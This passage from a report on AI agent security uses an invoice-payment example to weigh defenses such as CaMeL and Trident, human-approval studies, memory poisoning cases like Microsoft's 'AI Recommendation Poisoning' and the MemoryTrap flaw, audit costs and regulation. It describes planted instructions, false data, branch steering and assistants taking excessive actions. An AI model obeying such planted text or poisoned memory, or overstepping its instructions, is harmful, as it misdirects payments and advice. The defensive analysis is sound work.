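Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, reduces the need for human approval in another way. It takes the policies into account when planning, and it can ask a person to endorse a piece of content, which the software then treats as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for an agent that needed approval for every consequential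 action. The experiments assume that the person would stop any attack, but someone who endorsed a poisoned list of ten tasks by mistake would let them all through.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes CaMeL's use of Python for plans, because features like dynamic typing make it hard to prove in advance where information will go. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that dividing work among more agents keeps restrictive labels from spreading as far, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduces the usefulness lost to these labels.

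### A planted instruction and a false account number

Suppose an invoice from Norling contains an instruction to pay someone else as well. Under CaMeL, the quarantined model that reads the invoice can't call the payment tool, and the plan contains only one payment. If the instruction makes the model return the attacker's account number in place of the supplier's name, the lookup fails. The policy also rejects any account number that comes from an invoice. The attacker therefore doesn't get paid, even if the model treats the instruction as genuine.

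Suppose the contractor has changed the account number on Norling's page. The agent follows its plan, which is to look up the page and pay the account number listed there. The policy allows the payment because the number came from the right place and so has the right label. The contractor gets the money even though every part of the system worked as designed.

*Trident* gives a similar example, in which an agent may pay a caterer only at the account in the company's vendor records, so a false account number in the caterer's email can't redirect the payment. The agent takes the amount from the email because no trusted record contains it, but a cap limits the possible loss. This assumes that no attacker can write to the vendor records. The paper also acknowledges that Trident doesn't check whether content is true.

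False information can also influence which part of a plan the agent carries out. If the plan is to pay overdue invoices immediately and hold the others for the accountant, a false due date can make the agent pay an invoice immediately without adding a step to the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and, as a partial defense, has the agent check what it sees more than once. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, lets untrusted data determine which planned branch runs and guarantees only that the data can't add new branches.

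*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted instructions succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time against an undefended GPT-5.2 agent, while false data disguised as trusted data succeeded 49.1 percent of the time. CaMeL's separation of models alone lowered the success rate of false data to 25.0 percent. Its strictest labels lowered that rate to zero, but they also reduced completed tasks from 86.5 to 36.5 percent. The strict labels worked because the false data came from a source that the system could identify as untrusted. They would not have helped if a trusted source had been wrong.

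*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a further requirement, judgment integrity: an agent's decisions may depend only on the parts of untrusted content that are relevant to the task. This would prevent a model from following a hidden instruction to praise a paper it is reviewing, but not from using the contractor's account number, which is relevant to paying Norling.

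The firm could label the whole wiki as untrusted, since the contractor can edit it. CaMeL would then block the payment, but it would also block every legitimate payment that relies on the wiki, unless a person approved it. A separate list that only the finance department can change, like the one in the red-team exercise, avoids this problem. Somebody still has to make sure the numbers on it are right.

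### Asking a person

Each of these arrangements sends some decisions to a human, and people often approve requests without looking at them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

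The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so people may be more careful when their employer's money is at stake. But other studies also found that people miss a lot. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with an agent that an attack had compromised. Only 8.6 percent noticed a deception, and 2.7 percent identified it correctly. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios.

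In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. When people had to approve every action, they approved 40.3 percent of the requests for those seven. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since one of the actions was a phone call to confirm a flight, but the rate was still 32 percent without that call.

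Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This should have spared them repeated decisions, but they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8 percent of the excessive actions. Overall, the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among participants who decided on each action separately. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so this comparison is a little less reliable than if assignment had been fully random.

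Asking people for approval more often may make matters worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer five hundred requests a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer gets tired. Some people turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and human review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without being asked, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the action would do.

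Several products are now designed to ask users for confirmation less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before some actions, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites, and refuses some tasks. Anthropic went further in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. In this mode, a second model examines each action and blocks risky ones. It stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to its testers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

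This is good evidence for automated review of commands that look dangerous, but a payment to Norling at a false account number looks like any other payment.

Trident's results also depend on how users respond to its approval requests. No ReplanInject attack succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but up to 4.8 percent succeeded, depending on the model, when the user approved every request. If users approved dangerous requests as often as Anthropic's testers did, the rate would be close to that upper figure, although they may be more attentive because Trident asks only about once per task.

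Li and colleagues conclude that a useful warning should interrupt people and make the facts easy to check. For the invoice agent, a request that reads "Pay Norling Paper 1,840 euros?" does neither. An employee could read it carefully and still have no reason to refuse. The request should show the old and new account numbers, when the number changed, who changed it, and a phone number from a source the contractor can't edit. The payment tool could also require the employee to type in the last four digits of the account number as Norling reads them out over the phone, without showing those digits on the screen. The employee would then have to call before approving the payment.

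## The case for auditing unverified sources, and the objections

Calling Norling before one payment is cheap. Checking everything an agent reads is expensive, and the case for doing it rests on five premises:

1. Agents act on the content they retrieve.
2. People with a motive to mislead an agent can write to the places where it looks.
3. The harm can be serious and can stay hidden.
4. More robust models won't prevent it by themselves.
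5. Audits lower the risk at a bearable cost.

If all five premises are true, somebody should audit the sources that agents act on. Each premise is true of some agents and some content. Most of the objections are that the premises aren't true of everything an agent reads.

### Do agents act on what they retrieve?

A critic could conclude that a bad entry usually has no effect, because agents often don't follow planted text. In the single-domain MemoryDojo tests, when a search returned planted text that the researchers hadn't tuned, the agent followed it less than a quarter of the time. Developers also train models to treat retrieved text as information and not as orders.

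Those figures are for planted instructions, but the firm wants its agent to act on information. An agent that ignored the supplier pages couldn't pay anybody. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, false facts succeeded in 73.6 percent of attempts. The premise is most likely to hold for facts a task requires, which for the invoice agent are account numbers, amounts and approvals.

### Planted content outside the laboratory

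One objection is that researchers tend to assume attackers have more access than real ones do. AgentPoison, for example, assumes an attacker who can write to a hospital's store of solved database requests, which few real criminals can do. The best reply is evidence of what outsiders have planted in products that people use.

In February, Microsoft (2026) published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, which examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. Over 60 days, the company's security researchers found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant something in an assistant's memory. Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal gang. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor.

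The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. A click opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request tells the assistant to summarize the page, and also to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning. It traced the practice to free tools, such as the software package CiteMET, whose makers market them to website owners as a way to get cited by AI.

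The method gets around a defense that works against ordinary planted instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to treat commands in web pages as untrusted, but this command arrives in the user's own message, so even a model that applied every role label perfectly might obey it.

Microsoft documents attempts, but doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the line, or whether any later recommendation changed. In a demonstration with a made-up website, an assistant did save the site to its memory as a trusted source. But Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier. Its most alarming example, a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on poisoned advice, is hypothetical. The report is therefore good evidence that ordinary companies have the motive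 and the means, but it offers hardly any evidence of damage.

Other people have also planted text for AI to read. Retraction Watch reported on researchers who had an obvious motive for putting prompts for AI reviewers into their published papers.

Researchers have also shown that outsiders can write to the memory of a widely used product. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a security researcher describes MemoryTrap, a flaw he and his colleagues at Cisco found in Claude Code. (OWASP is a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software security risks.) In their demonstration, a developer copied a code project and let the agent help. The agent found that some packages were missing and suggested installing them, and the developer agreed. A malicious package then wrote to the agent's lasting memory and global settings, where it could influence work on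 other projects, even after a restart. The attack needed only a routine approval from the victim.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, list more incidents, including an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, and say that the risks are not theoretical. Their list is weaker evidence than it looks because it describes each incident in only a few words and doesn't separate researchers' demonstrations from real attacks. They also use one of the incidents, the "Replit meltdown", to illustrate agents that go wrong on their own.

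These cases support the fear that an outsider could get a sentence into the invoice agent's memory. They don't show how often insiders tamper with supplier pages, but employees were diverting payments long before firms had agents, so a firm has reason to take insider tampering seriously even without a study of AI.

### Serious harm and hidden harm

Any harm done by the 31 companies Microsoft identified was probably mostly slanted advice on subjects such as event planning and sales software. None of these cases involves a firm that lost money because somebody poisoned its knowledge base. Defenders of auditing can rightly answer that hidden harm produces no reports, but there would also be no reports if the harm didn't exist.

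Harms differ in how serious they are and how easy they are to detect. A diverted payment is serious, but it comes to light within weeks because Norling will ask for its money. A slanted recommendation may never be discovered, but most recommendations don't matter much. Some harms are both serious and hard to detect, such as when an agent secretly copies every invoice to an outsider or gives bad advice on a very large purchase.

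The argument works if the harm is either irreversible or unlikely to be noticed, so its premise should join these conditions with "or" instead of "and". If the bank can't recall a payment, finding the mistake three weeks later helps little, so the firm should check beforehand. Where nobody would ever complain, inspecting the memory may be the only way to find the mistake. This change makes the premise easier to defend, but it also means that the two kinds of harm call for different audits, one of payment details before use and one of stored notes from time to time.

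### Waiting for better models

The newest models resist planted instructions far better than those of 2024, as the replayed competition attacks showed. If that continues, a firm could reasonably ask why it should build an auditing system for a problem its model supplier is about to solve.

Part of the answer is that repairs often have to be made outside the model. After Cisco reported MemoryTrap, Anthropic changed the software around the model so that it no longer placed the user's memories in the system prompt, where they had unusual authority. The OWASP post calls this the right fix for the path the researchers had found. A more skeptical model might have helped, but the firm using the agent could not have known how much.

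More importantly, even a model that never obeyed a planted command would still use the contractor's false account number. A more capable model might notice that the number changed last week and ask for confirmation. That would help, but the model would then be doing the audit itself, which it can do only if the firm has kept a history of the page and lets the model see it. Better models may well make audits cheaper, but the audits would still need those records.

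### What audits cost and what they miss

Most of the serious objections concern the claim that audits lower the risk at a bearable cost.

Auditing may be worth the cost for some statements but not for others. Suppose the firm has 200 suppliers, one stored account number in a thousand is false, and a call to check a number costs 5 dollars. Calling every supplier costs 1,000 dollars. If a false number would cost the firm 10,000 dollars before anyone noticed, the expected loss is 200 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 2,000 dollars, so the calls are worth making, provided they catch nearly every false number. But if the firm also has 100,000 other statements in its wiki, checking them at 5 dollars each would cost 500,000 dollars, and most of them could be wrong without costing the firm anything.

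**Nobody can audit the open web.** This objection is correct, because pages change after someone has checked them, and an agent may read one that nobody at the firm has seen. The usual substitute is a list of respectable domains, but a respectable publisher can still publish a false statement. For example, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, has a summary that puts the number of companies involved at over 50. Microsoft counted 50 prompts and 31 companies. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says it isn't an official view, but an agent that trusted the domain could easily repeat the mistake, even though comparing the summary with Microsoft's own page takes only a minute.

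Auditing the web can only mean checking a particular claim when the agent is about to rely on it. This is feasible for a single figure that a decision depends on, but not for every sentence in a research report that draws on 300 web pages. A firm that wants such reports has to accept some unverified content.

**People can't read thousands of memory notes.** At half a minute each, 2,000 notes would take nearly 17 hours. Reading a random sample doesn't help much when few notes are false. If three of the 2,000 are false and the auditor reads 200, the chance of seeing at least one false note is about 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent.

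The auditor does better by choosing notes by their possible consequences. Perhaps 40 of the 2,000 notes mention bank details or approvals, and reading those takes 20 minutes. A person can also read new notes as they arrive. With 60 invoices a month and one note for each, that takes half an hour a month, though a busier agent would soon produce more notes than one person could read.

Software can cover the rest. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a free program that sits between an agent and its memory store and checks every read and write with a series of detectors and a written policy. This deals with the volume but leaves the harder problem of recognizing a false note that looks normal.

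**An audit can give false assurance.** Kaharova and Komenda illustrate this with an invented bank assistant in their conference talk *Trust No History*. An audit that searches for commands would flag a stored rule telling the assistant to approve a company's transfers, but would miss a note that merely describes the company as an old partner whose payments somebody has already authorized. The filter that Ahad and colleagues tested failed in much the same way on plausible policy documents.

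A checking rule can also be weaker than the principle behind it. OWASP advises developers to require two factors before a high-impact memory reaches an agent, such as a good provenance score and a tag showing that a person has verified it. Velida offers sample code for this in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*. The code requires a trust score of at least 0.7 and either a person's verification or an age of less than 24 hours. New messages start with a score of 1, so a planted message would pass both tests for its first 24 hours without anyone having looked at it. A developer who copied the code might believe they had followed OWASP's advice.

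An audit that gives false assurance can leave a firm worse off than no audit. If employees used to catch six in ten false account numbers, and they stop checking because of an audit that catches five in ten, the firm will send more money to the wrong accounts than before. This risk is a good reason to publish what an audit covered and to keep the old checks, but not to give up auditing, since smoke alarms can also give false assurance and are still worth having.

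**Auditor models can be fooled.** The auditor model in Liu and colleagues' tests was unreliable. Because the auditor has to read the planted text, an attacker can write it to fool the auditor as well as the agent. A second model adds less protection if it shares the first one's weaknesses. If the agent falls for one planted note in five and the auditor misses one in five, one note in 25 gets past both when their mistakes are independent, but one in five does when they run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

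A firm can reduce this risk by using simple programs for routine checks and giving a model only the questions that need judgment. A program that compares two account numbers won't report a match when they differ, however a document is worded. Deciding whether a note about approvals sounds odd takes judgment, so the firm has to accept an imperfect auditor or pay a person to do it.

**Strict rules shut out useful sources.** Velida suggests letting a message's trust decay with age, so that after d days it is

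T = T_0 × e^(−0.01d)

where T_0 is the starting score. The software drops a message when T falls below 0.5, unless a person has verified it. A message that starts at 1 lasts ln 2 / 0.01, or about 69 days. An invoice agent with this rule would forget a supplier who bills every three months before each new invoice arrived. It would also forget a false note about that supplier, which is the point of the rule, but the firm would pay for this in repeated questions.

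The objection is strongest against systems that can only admit or exclude a note. A firm can instead keep an unverified note and limit what the agent may do based on it. A note from an unknown source could be enough for the agent to phone Norling, but never enough for it to change an account number. This keeps most of the useful content, but every summary has to preserve the labels on unverified notes.

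### Auditing less, or restricting the agent instead

These objections do not refute the argument, but they do make its conclusion look too broad. Two narrower ones are available.

A firm could audit only the content that drives irreversible actions. For the invoice agent, that means account numbers, approval rules and notes about either, which make up a small part of the wiki. The sums above support this approach, but it is hard to work out which content drives an action. A note about how Norling prefers to communicate looks harmless, but the agent might use the email address in it to confirm a change of bank. The narrower audit would also miss the quiet harms entirely. Saving a slanted opinion about a supplier, for example, is reversible, and nobody would think to list it as an action.

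The alternative is to leave the sources alone and restrict what the agent can do. The firm could cap payments, limit the total sent to new accounts and take away the agent's permission to edit pages. Restrictions have a great advantage over auditing because they work even when nobody recognizes a false entry. Designs such as CaMeL take this approach furthest. If a firm could afford only one, restrictions would be the better choice against most planted instructions.

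Restrictions fail in two situations. In the first, an approved source contains a false fact, and the agent acts on it in ways the firm allows. In the second, the agent only gives advice. An assistant that recommends a supplier hasn't called a payment tool, so a policy has nothing to block, and the damage happens when someone follows the advice. Microsoft's cases are all of the second kind.

The two approaches therefore suit different content and overlap less than the debate between them suggests. Restricting the payment tool to a separate list of accounts limits what the agent can do. It also shrinks the audit from a whole wiki to 200 lines, though somebody still has to check them. For advice, the firm can periodically review the assistant's memory, as Microsoft recommends, and ask for the evidence behind any recommendation that matters. The five premises support auditing content in proportion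 to the harm it can cause, which is much less work than auditing everything an agent reads.

### What the rules and guidance ask for

Some guidance goes further than this, but little of it is binding.

OWASP's guidance comes closest to the content that agents retrieve. Its 2025 list for agents has an entry on memory and context poisoning, numbered ASI06. Velida quotes its nine guidelines, which ask developers to do the following, among other things:

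- scan everything before the agent saves it
- admit only authenticated, curated sources
- record where each entry came from and watch for suspicious updates
- keep an agent's own output from automatically becoming trusted memory
- let unverified entries expire, and keep snapshots so that a bad change can be undone

For the invoice agent, these would cover its notes and much of its knowledge base, but OWASP can't enforce them. Velida's hobby project, a health tracker with one user, shows how far one willing developer got. He had separated sessions and avoided storing raw tool results, but hadn't yet added scanning before saving, an expiry date for conversations, trust scores or tests with poisoned histories.

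The US government has so far mostly asked questions. In January 2026, CAISI issued NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), with answers due by March 9. The request focuses on agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excludes chatbots and RAG systems that aren't set up to act autonomously, unless they affect the security of agents. This scope clearly includes the invoice agent, which moves money, but mostly excludes assistants that only give advice, along with most poisoned recommendations. CAISI did ask about managing untrusted data, undoing unwanted actions and how widely agents already work on the open internet, but not specifically about how to audit a knowledge base.

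Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, promote standards and help organizations share information. One response, *Agent Security RFI*, predicts that without mature frameworks, firms will either be too cautious to use agents or keep using them until a serious breach forces a correction.

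The details of the filings favor restricting agents over auditing sources. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists among the most common requests a policy layer that enforces fixed rules, narrow permissions, separate identities for agents, monitoring with rollback, and more human oversight where the risk is higher. The list also includes standardized evaluations, but not checks on the content of knowledge bases. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* now aims for voluntary guidelines and industry-led standards, so the firm isn't obliged to do any of this.

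Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding and requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. It covers manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. A planted page would arguably be such an input, although the article doesn't mention knowledge bases or agents' memories.

It doesn't apply yet, because amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The amendments came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, lawmakers wanted companies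 to have the technical standards before the requirements took effect.

Even then, Article 15 probably won't apply to the invoice agent, since paying suppliers isn't one of the listed fields. It should apply to an agent that screens job applicants, so from the end of 2027 the provider of such an agent will have to guard against hidden lines like the one in David C's example CV.
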